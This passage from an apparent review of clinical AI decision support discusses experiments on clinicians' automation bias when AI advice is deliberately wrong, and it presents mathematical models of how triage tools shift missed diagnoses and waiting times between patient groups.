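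Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been in each group, from 0 to 100.

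| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

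In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions helped make the classification look right. On these averages, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered but only about 14 of the others, because the physicians withheld an effective drug from more than two in five of that group. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. The same could happen with a real tool. If software labels some patients as unlikely to benefit from intensive care and doctors therefore admit fewer of them, more of those patients may die, which would make the label seem accurate.

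The second experiment shows another obstacle to learning. The physicians left an average of only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

Another, simpler explanation for the high ratings is that physicians who gave a rating near 70 may have been reporting the percentage of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%, instead of the difference the drug made. But this would not explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

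Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and 60 patients would be weak evidence against a system tested on thousands. Vinas and colleagues reply that the ratings, at least, should have followed the recoveries the physicians saw. That seems fair, but the experiment is stronger evidence that a wrong label is hard to correct from experience than that physicians trust AI too much. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

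### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists in Germany 24 sets of pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's estimate beside their own and could change their answer. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that it was wrong about five particular lesions.

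When dermatologists started with a correct answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 63%. Accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 79%.

They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 82 times, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times. As with Goddard's general practitioners, disuse was a much larger problem than misuse. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 7 points on the lesions the AI got wrong. Accuracy rose by only 3 points on the others, but there were nearly four times as many of them.

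The dermatologists had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and that answer was still on the screen when they decided whether to change it, which probably made them more likely to keep it. The scoring also missed some reliance on the AI, because a dermatologist could move a long way towards its estimate without the answer switching between correct and incorrect. Küper and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random, regardless of difficulty, so some may have been easy to reject.

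Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI slightly less, so its wrong advice misled them a little less and they benefited a little less from its correct advice.

### Distrust without rejection

The dermatologists mostly kept to their own judgement, but clinicians in another experiment often accepted wrong advice despite doubting it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 vignettes each. A chatbot drafted the cases and recommendations, and a physician checked them. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

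For each vignette, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost points. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

The true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher than 50%, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Most participants were nurses, who seldom make diagnoses like these alone, and the researchers did not check anyone's professional licence. They also did not ask participants for their own diagnosis. A nurse who doubted a recommendation but had no better idea may have seen little point in rejecting it.

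Even so, the experiment shows the risk of judging the safety of software from questionnaires. Hospital staff who say they are sceptical of a tool may still miss its errors. The participants were more sceptical of the AI's errors but missed half of them, even though they had just learned from earlier vignettes that the AI was often wrong.

### Experience and ear infections

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong advice better than their less experienced colleagues. An experiment on ear infections seems to show the same pattern, though the difference is smaller than it first appears.

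Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 pictures of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care physicians in Sweden. Participants had to decide whether each picture showed a normal eardrum, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum. They judged all the pictures without help, then saw them again in a new order with probabilities from an invented AI. The probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three.

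The AI raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, but on the three pictures the AI got wrong, all groups did worse than they had without its help.

| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Hedman and colleagues report an automation bias index of 1.2 for the least experienced physicians and 0.9 for the most experienced. They interpret values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. Judging by their overall totals, the index seems to be the number of correct answers people gave up after wrong advice (174) divided by the number they kept (148), which gives 1.2. If so, the least experienced physicians gave up about 55% of their correct answers and the most experienced about 47%. A difference of this size could easily be due to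 chance, because only 34 physicians were in the most experienced group and only three pictures had wrong advice.

The bias therefore affected experienced physicians too, despite a value below 1. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, more than in any other group, because it was higher to begin with.

People also change their minds when they see a picture twice. Participants abandoned a correct answer 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with it. Second thoughts can therefore explain some of the changes after wrong advice, but probably not most.

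Other small studies found a larger effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans that an AI had sometimes marked falsely. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with its false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both without the AI and with its false marks.

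Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an even sharper contrast. When their software gave wrong advice about whether a child had autism, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four of them by trainees.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that found 13 studies with separate results for correct and incorrect AI advice, also concludes that experts are less likely to follow incorrect advice. Experience probably helps, perhaps partly because experts are more often already sure of the right answer. If so, incorrect advice would be most likely to mislead them in cases that are difficult even for them.

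### Collapsed lungs and extra scans

Advice can also change which tests doctors order. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, and a small one is easy to miss on a chest X-ray. A CT scan shows it much better, but it costs more, takes longer and exposes the patient to more radiation. Software that reads X-rays well might reduce the need for such scans.

In a simulation reported in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax, to 231 doctors who worked in emergency departments in Türkiye. The doctors first judged each X-ray without AI, then saw it with the output of a commercial AI program, which drew a box around any pneumothorax it found. The share of cases in which they wanted a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

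Most of the increase was in patients with a pneumothorax, for whom requests rose by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points for those without. In the less obvious cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of these they asked for a scan after seeing the AI's mark. The paper concludes that the software redirected the use of CT without reducing it.

The size of the increase in scan requests is doubtful because the two questions were different. The first question was whether there was a pneumothorax, and only doctors who chose "not sure" could request a scan. For the second, all doctors were asked directly about a scan. Requests rose even for patients without a pneumothorax, where the program had correctly marked nothing on the X-ray, so the change of question probably explains some of the increase.

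The program was also right about all 20 X-rays, so the study did not test wrong advice. If doctors respond to a false mark by ordering a scan, as they did with true marks, the patient will have an unnecessary test but the scan will expose the error. A missed pneumothorax is more dangerous, because an unmarked X-ray gives the doctor no reason to order the scan that would reveal it.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

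Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that experiments with planted errors may show little about AI in particular, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter would have misled participants in Qazi's trial as much as the chatbot did.

The objection applies to every experiment in which wrong advice lowered accuracy and was attributed only to an AI. Vinas and colleagues' own earlier work gives it some support, because they found the same pattern when they ran the same experiments with members of the public, without explicitly attributing the classification to an AI.

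Testing the objection requires a group that receives the same wrong advice from a human. Another group should get no advice, to show how many errors people make anyway. If the AI's and the human's advice reduce accuracy equally, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about that task. If the AI's advice reduces it more, something about the machine makes people less critical.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human. The study gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the experiment attributed it to an AI called CHEST-AI and the other half to an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. The study described both sources in otherwise identical terms, as performing as well as experts in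 the field.

Wrong advice reduced accuracy considerably, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as much. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, as did 42% of the physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who read fewer X-rays. Another 28% of the radiologists resisted the wrong advice both times, compared with 17% of the other physicians.

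This is good evidence for the objection, at least for chest X-rays, but it is not conclusive. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, and the study could have missed a modest difference between the labels. Gaube and colleagues also did not include a group that received no advice.

The source of the advice may matter in other circumstances. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but gave only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites work in which people penalised machines more heavily than human experts for the same rate of error.

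| Experiment | Wrong advice | Unaided answers for comparison | Same advice from a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 vignettes | No | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | A worthless classification | No | No |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 lesions | Yes | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 vignettes | No | No |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 eardrums | Yes | No |
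| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | No | Yes |

None of these experiments compares AI advice with both unaided answers and advice from a human. Some others include unaided answers but no human adviser. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 125 American clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions, and their treatment decisions were significantly less accurate than those clinicians made alone. They gave more unnecessary treatment and withheld more treatment that patients needed.

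Another experiment shows why unaided answers are needed for comparison. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI suggested diagnoses while physicians interviewed simulated patients. It ran in every consultation, but only some of the physicians could see its suggestions. The AI sometimes made errors, none of which were planted. When it was wrong and physicians could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant.

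As in Goddard's combined ECG studies, many participants who seemed to follow the AI would probably have made the same error alone. The breast-imaging simulation mentioned earlier counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the participant would have given it without the AI.

The objection affects what researchers should call the problem, and possibly how hospitals should deal with it. If doctors are as easily misled by a colleague as by a program, a course about the weaknesses of AI may help less than better habits of checking advice from anyone. But the wrong advice is no less harmful to the patient. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it, whereas software may present its answer first. A faulty program can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses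 it, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient.

### Planted errors and real patients

As in the laboratory research, the AI's error rates were far higher than a hospital would tolerate, from 14% of suggestions in the eardrum study to 52% in Choudhury's. Researchers need many errors because if the AI failed only once in a thousand cases, each physician would have to review thousands of cases. The total number of mistakes in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients a real tool would harm.

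The high error rates in these experiments could make clinicians seem either more or less likely to accept wrong advice than they are in practice. People in laboratory studies caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, so the experiments may underestimate how often clinicians would accept a rare error.

Other features probably have the opposite effect. No patient was at risk, and a physician filling in an online survey may take less care than one who will have to explain a missed cancer. Gaube's physicians expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on all eight cases and were entered in a raffle. Participants also had less information than usual, since Hedman's physicians could not examine the child or test how the eardrum moved. In a hospital, somebody else might also catch the error later. Because these influences oppose each other, a figure such as Choudhury's 50% cannot be applied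 to a ward.

The small samples are another weakness. Dratsch tested 27 radiologists and Qazi 44 physicians, and the larger experiments often relied on very few cases with wrong advice. A result from three eardrums may depend on which three the researchers chose. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice misled doctors much more on some X-rays than on others, especially when the abnormality was in a place doctors are known to overlook.

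*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real program's own errors rather than invented ones. It tested 94 radiographers and radiography students, who take X-rays, with a program for finding abnormalities in arms and hands. The program had done well on its developers' test images but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations from a hospital. In Reason's terms, this weakness on hospital images was a latent condition. The program's feedback generally improved accuracy when it was right, though not for students looking at abnormal X-rays, and did not help when it was wrong.

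In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the software is useful to clinicians. For example, a wrong risk score may lead a doctor to re-examine the patient and make a better decision than the doctor or the software would have made alone. An experiment that measures only whether the doctor agrees with the score would miss this benefit.

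Qazi's trial remains relevant even though newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, the model it used. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the result shows how physicians respond when they see an error, however rarely that happens. The errors that newer models still make may be harder to spot, if Moberg was right that implausible errors are the easiest to dismiss.

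## Models of how triage tools shift error and delay

Experiments with planted errors show that clinicians follow wrong advice, but the error rates in these experiments are artificial. A mathematical model can instead use rates that seem realistic for a particular hospital to work out which patients gain and which lose, though the results are only as reliable as the assumptions. A model can also reveal effects that a clinician who sees one patient at a time would not notice, such as errors and delays shifting from some patients to others.

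The three calculations below are illustrations with invented numbers. They concern the tool's threshold, the clinician who sees its output, and the queue.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 emergency department patients, 100 of them urgent, and the hospital must choose between two thresholds.

| Illustration 1 | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
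| Specificity | 80% | 65% |
| Urgent patients rated as not urgent (under-triage) | 10 | 5 |
| Other patients rated as urgent (over-triage) | 180 | 315 |
| All patients rated as urgent | 270 | 410 |

The lower threshold halves under-triage but over-triages another 135 patients, or 27 for each extra urgent patient identified. It is worth choosing if under-triaging one patient does more than 27 times as much harm as over-triaging one, which is plausible for heart attacks but much less so for broken wrists. The ratio depends on prevalence. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were urgent, the lower threshold would identify one more of them and over-triage another 147 patients.

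This comparison assumes that staff look after 410 "urgent" patients as carefully as 270. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, based partly on their study of mammography software. Radiologists spend time working out why each extra prompt is there, which leaves less time and attention for the rest of the image. They may then miss a cancer even if they don't trust the software. In the illustration, if the extra work led staff to overlook five of the 95 urgent patients the tool had flagged, the lower threshold would save nobody and would only move the errors from the triage desk to the treatment area.

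### When the tool is silent

The second illustration uses 1,000 patients who all have the same disease. A clinician working alone misses 10% of them, and so does the tool. When the clinician uses the tool, she misses 2% of the patients it flags and 50% of those it doesn't flag.

| Illustration 2 | Patients | Missed by the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 900 | 18 |
| Tool is silent | 100 | 50 |
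| Total with the tool | 1,000 | 68 |
| Total without the tool | 1,000 | 100 |

The tool reduces total misses from 10% to 6.8%, but 5 of those 6.8 percentage points come from cases the tool missed first. If the clinician and the tool were independent checks, both would fail for only 1% of patients (10% of 10%).

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, developed this kind of model for mammography. They first considered a simpler one, in which the radiologist searches the films alone and then looks at the computer's prompts, so that a cancer escapes detection only if both overlook it. They rejected it because nobody could be sure that radiologists worked that way, even when told to. Their second model makes no assumption about how the prompts affect the radiologist:

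Total misses = (misses when the tool flags × share flagged) + (misses when the tool is silent × share not flagged)

In the illustration, this is (2% × 90%) + (50% × 10%) = 6.8%.

Because of the gap between 50% and 2%, each extra percentage point of disease that the tool misses adds 0.48 points to the clinician's misses. Without the tool she misses 10%, which is 8 points more than the 2% she would miss with a perfect tool. The tool therefore stops reducing her misses once it misses 16.7% of patients with the disease (8 ÷ 0.48). Improving the software cannot take her misses below 2% unless she also gets better at handling the patients it flags.

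The break-even point holds only if clinicians' habits stay the same. Clinicians might check less as the tool improves, as people did in laboratory experiments. Strigini and colleagues accept this, but think radiologists may not notice small changes in the software used for breast screening, because fewer than 1% of the women have cancer and radiologists rarely see the software miss a case.

The tool may not have caused all 50 misses that occur when it gives no alert, because some of those patients may be hard for anyone to diagnose. Suppose the clinician alone would have missed 10 of these 100 patients and 90 of the other 900. The tool then prevents 72 misses among the 900 and causes 40 among the 100. If she alone would instead have missed 40 of the 100 and 60 of the 900, the tool prevents 42 misses and causes 10. Total misses fall by 32 in both cases, so a trial that counted only total misses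 could not distinguish a tool that shifts many errors from one that shifts few.

### Correlated misses

Engineers often estimate the value of a second check by multiplying failure rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) does this for a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%, and concludes that together they would miss 6%. The paper applies this argument to cases where human and AI errors are only weakly correlated, which is the right condition but may well not hold in medicine.

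Strigini and colleagues show that when the tool and the clinician do not fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that the tool and the clinician, each working alone, would miss 100 of 1,000 patients, and that 40 of those patients are the same. Both checks would then fail for 4% of all patients, with 1 percentage point coming from the product (10% × 10%) and 3 from the covariance.

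Checks can fail on the same cases even if their designers never communicate. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently written versions of a program. Across a million tests of each version, the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. The paper also cites a mammography study which found that lesions radiologists have trouble diagnosing are difficult for AI too.

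Correlation also arises when one check influences the other. The clinician may defer to the tool, or a chatbot's answer may follow the clinician's. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. If a doctor tells a chatbot what she suspects before asking for a second opinion, it may simply repeat hers.

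Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a tool, hospitals measure how often clinicians and the model err on the same cases among their own patients. In their invented example, a hospital reviews 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, which gives total error rates of 9.5% for the clinician and 7.5% for the model. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed rate is 2.1 times as high.

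The audit is a good idea, but it needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a tool if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the independent rate. They calculate that, at these error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases. An audit of ordinary size might detect a large overlap, but it could hardly ever show that there was none.

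Correlation also affects which improvements are worth making. Strigini and colleagues give an example in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. Readers using the tool miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers that figure only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cancers without a prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. A vendor that reports only average sensitivity therefore omits much of what a hospital needs to know.

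### One tool in many hospitals

Hospitals sometimes ask two clinicians to assess the same patient, and a second reader is routine in British breast screening. This works because people tend to miss different things. If two clinicians each independently miss 10% of patients with a disease, both miss only 10 in every 1,000 of those patients.

If both clinicians use the tool from the second illustration, it will normally give them the same output for the same scan. Almost none of the 900 patients it flags will be missed by both. Each clinician misses half of the 100 it does not flag, so about 25 are missed by both. Each clinician is more accurate than before, but the pair now misses two and a half times as many patients.

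The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because two unaided clinicians would also find some of the same patients difficult. If each missed 40 of the 100 difficult patients and 60 of the rest, they would both miss about 20 of the same patients, which is closer to 25 but still lower.

The same thing happens when a patient goes to another hospital for a second opinion, or returns months later with the same symptoms. If every hospital uses the same tool, a patient whose disease is atypical for that tool will be atypical at all of them. There need not be more misses in total than if each hospital had its own equally accurate tool, but the same people are missed repeatedly. Buying a different chatbot for the second opinion may not help much. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each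 other's.

However, sharing a tool does not always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training shared more errors than those who had it only during the task. But in a second experiment, novices who had worked with AI help shared fewer errors once it was removed. The timing of the help seems to matter, at least for beginners.

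### The radiologist's queue

In the third illustration, which concerns delay, one radiologist reads scans in the order they arrive and never interrupts one scan to start another. Scans arrive at random. Reading times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few long ones. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time. A tool then starts moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue. One scan in ten shows the disease, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

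In every 100 scans, the tool flags nine of the ten with disease and nine of the 90 without it, or 18 in all. The other 82 include one scan with disease that the tool missed.

| Illustration 3: average wait in minutes | Radiologist 80% busy | Radiologist 95% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan, without the tool | 40 | 190 |
| Flagged scans | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Unflagged scans, including missed disease | 46.7 | 229 |

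Deriving the formulas behind the table takes only a few steps. Both Virtamo's lecture notes *Priority queues* and *The M/G/1 priority system* include derivations.

A newly arrived scan must first wait for the radiologist to finish any scan she is already reading. There is an 80% chance that she is reading one, and with exponential reading times she then has an expected 10 minutes left, however long ago she began. Across all arrivals, the average wait for her to finish, R, is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes.

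The new scan also has to wait for the scans ahead of it. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, W. Multiplying that number by the reading time gives the work ahead. The arrival rate multiplied by the reading time is simply the share of time the radiologist is busy, which queueing theorists call ρ, so the work ahead is ρW. Without the tool:

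W = R + ρW, so W = R ÷ (1 − ρ) = 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes

A flagged scan waits for the current read and for other flagged scans, but not for the rest. Flagged scans are 18% of the total and so take up 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144 of the radiologist's time. Call this ρ₁:

W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, so W₁ = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁) = 8 ÷ 0.856 = 9.3 minutes

An unflagged scan waits for the current read, for the flagged scans already in the queue and for the unflagged ones ahead of it. It also waits for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. If ρ₂ is the share of time that unflagged scans take up:

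W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂

The first two terms on the right add up to W₁, and ρ₁ + ρ₂ is ρ. This leaves:

W₂ = W₁ ÷ (1 − ρ) = 9.3 ÷ 0.2 = 46.7 minutes

An unflagged scan therefore waits five times as long as a flagged one when the radiologist is 80% busy, and 20 times as long when she is 95% busy. A heavier workload increases both the delay for patients whose disease the tool misses and the time saved for those it flags. Missed patients wait about 7 minutes longer because of the tool at 80%, and 39 minutes longer at 95%, when the wait was already more than three hours. Flagged patients save about 31 minutes at 80% and nearly three hours at 95%.

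### Why the average wait does not change

With the tool, the average wait over all patients is (0.18 × 9.3) + (0.82 × 46.7) = 40 minutes, the same as before. This follows from a result Kleinrock (1965) proved in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. Multiplying each group's average wait by the share of time that group keeps the server busy, then adding the results, always gives the same total.

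The formulas above confirm it for two groups. Replacing W₂ with W₁ ÷ (1 − ρ) gives:

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = W₁ × (ρ₁ − ρρ₁ + ρ₂) ÷ (1 − ρ) = W₁ × ρ(1 − ρ₁) ÷ (1 − ρ) = ρR ÷ (1 − ρ) = ρW

If the average scan takes equally long in every group, each group's share of the radiologist's time is proportional to its number of scans. Dividing both sides by ρ then shows that the average wait over all patients is still W.

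Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, proves the law with almost no algebra. If two neighbours in the queue swap places, the one who moves back waits longer by the other's reading time, and the one who moves forward waits less by the first one's reading time. When the reading times are equal, these changes cancel. Any new order can be reached through a series of such swaps, so the total wait stays the same. Dijkstra also shows that the law does not hold exactly with several servers, because the order can affect whether one of them runs out of work early.

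The average wait can change if reading times differ. Reading quick scans first lowers it, because each one delays the others only briefly. In *The M/G/1 priority system*, a server that is busy 80% of the time cuts the average wait by more than half by always taking the shortest job next. For this radiologist, that would mean a drop from 40 minutes to about 19. If scans that show disease take longer to read than normal ones, a triage tool puts slower scans first and raises the average slightly.

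The amount of work matters more than small differences in reading time. If false alarms led doctors to order 5% more scans, the radiologist would be busy 84% of the time and the average wait would rise from 40 minutes to 52.5. If a tool let her read each scan 5% faster, the average wait would fall to about 30 minutes. A tool that only reorders the list doesn't change the average wait. In every 100 scans, it shortens the wait by an average of about 27 minutes for each of the ten patients with disease and lengthens it by about three minutes for each of the other 90.

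The queue also affects the choice of threshold in the first illustration. Suppose that those 1,000 patients are waiting for this radiologist, who is 80% busy. The lower threshold reduces under-triage, but urgent patients still wait 14.3 minutes on average, the same as at the higher threshold. Five more of them move to the front of the queue, but so many other patients move there too that the front advances more slowly. The five urgent patients who are still missed wait almost 60 minutes, compared with 51 at the higher threshold.

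### Several tools and several diseases

So far, every patient without the target disease has counted as someone who can wait. Some of them have another urgent condition that the tool is not designed to detect.

FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled the simpler case of one tool and one disease in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, and released QuCAD, software that simulates the queue. In their model, the radiologist stops reading as soon as a flagged scan arrives and later resumes where she left off. With one radiologist who is 80% busy, 10-minute reads, 10% prevalence, 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity, the tool cuts the 40-minute wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes. The formulas above give a saving of about 29 minutes if she finishes each scan first, so the interruptions account for about 7 minutes of the benefit.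 The model adds no time for returning to an interrupted scan.

In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended this to several tools and diseases, with software called multi-QuCAD. Their main example is a queue of brain scans with three urgent conditions: large vessel occlusion (a blocked major artery, which causes a stroke), and subdural and subarachnoid haemorrhages (bleeds in different layers around the brain). One tool checks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, but none checks for subarachnoid bleeds, which the researchers ranked as more urgent than subdural ones for this example.

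Reads take 30 minutes, so the average wait without any tool is two hours when the radiologist is 80% busy. Mastrianni and colleagues plot their results as curves. Putting their inputs into the formulas above, with no interruptions and equal priority for all flagged scans, gives these averages:

| Patients | Number per 1,000 scans | Wait with both tools | Change from 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
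| Blocked artery (tool) | 38 | 38 min | −82 min |
| Subdural bleed (tool) | 147 | 37 min | −83 min |
| Subarachnoid bleed (no tool) | 37 | 139 min | +19 min |
| None of these | 778 | 139 min | +19 min |

If flagged scans interrupt the radiologist, the delay for subarachnoid bleeds rises to about 24 minutes. These patients wait as long as healthy people who had the same kind of scan, because the tools cannot tell the two groups apart.

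Ranking the flagged scans by urgency does not help patients with subarachnoid bleeds. Mastrianni and colleagues compared a queue in which all flagged scans have equal priority with one in which suspected blocked arteries come first, and the delay for subarachnoid bleeds was about the same. The ranking only reorders patients who are already ahead of them. Making the subdural tool less specific does help, because it then flags more subarachnoid bleeds by mistake. With enough false alarms, patients with subarachnoid bleeds gain time instead of losing it, but patients with subdural bleeds wait longer.

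A simpler version of the model includes only the tool for blocked arteries and leaves out subarachnoid bleeds. Patients with subdural bleeds then wait longer than they would without the tool. The added wait is less than about 15 minutes at the threshold that saves the most time for patients with blocked arteries. As the threshold falls further and false alarms multiply, the added wait grows to about 50 minutes and the benefit for patients with blocked arteries shrinks. Adding the second tool removes most of the delay for patients with subdural bleeds and barely affects those with blocked arteries, but it shifts the delay to whichever urgent condition still has no tool.

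The example probably exaggerates the danger to patients with subarachnoid bleeds. Manufacturers' summaries did not give separate accuracy figures for subdural bleeds, so the researchers used the average of 12 tools that detect bleeding anywhere inside the skull. A real tool of that kind would presumably flag many subarachnoid bleeds too. The result is more worrying for urgent conditions that look unlike anything the tools search for.

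### When shifting delay is still a gain

The conservation law applies to minutes of delay, but a minute of delay harms some patients more than others. The purpose of triage is to move delay from patients who are harmed by it to patients who are not. *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, a conference poster by FDA researchers Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, uses a published estimate for strokes caused by a blocked artery. For every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts, 3.9% of patients end up with less disability.

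Suppose this is the disease in the third illustration and 1,000 scans include 100 such strokes. The tool flags 90 of these patients, who each save about 31 minutes, and about seven of them would have less disability as a result. It misses the other ten, who each lose about 7 minutes, and an expected 0.2 of them would have more disability. If the remaining 900 patients can wait an extra three minutes without harm, the tool is clearly worth having.

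This assumes that the benefit grows linearly and that each minute saved in the queue brings treatment forward by a minute. If the clot-removal team has not yet arrived at the hospital, the patient still waits, but at a later stage of care. Researchers would have to measure treatment times to know whether patients are treated sooner, because a model of the reading list can't show this.

The brain-scan example is less clear. For every 1,000 scans, patients with blocked arteries and subdural bleeds wait about 15,300 fewer minutes in total, while those with subarachnoid bleeds wait about 720 more. The added delay would cancel the gain only if each minute were about 21 times as harmful to patients with subarachnoid bleeds as to the others. That seems unlikely on average, but it might be true of a patient who bleeds again while waiting. A hospital can accept the overall gain and still try to protect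 patients with subarachnoid bleeds, for instance by letting doctors mark a scan as urgent when the symptoms are alarming.

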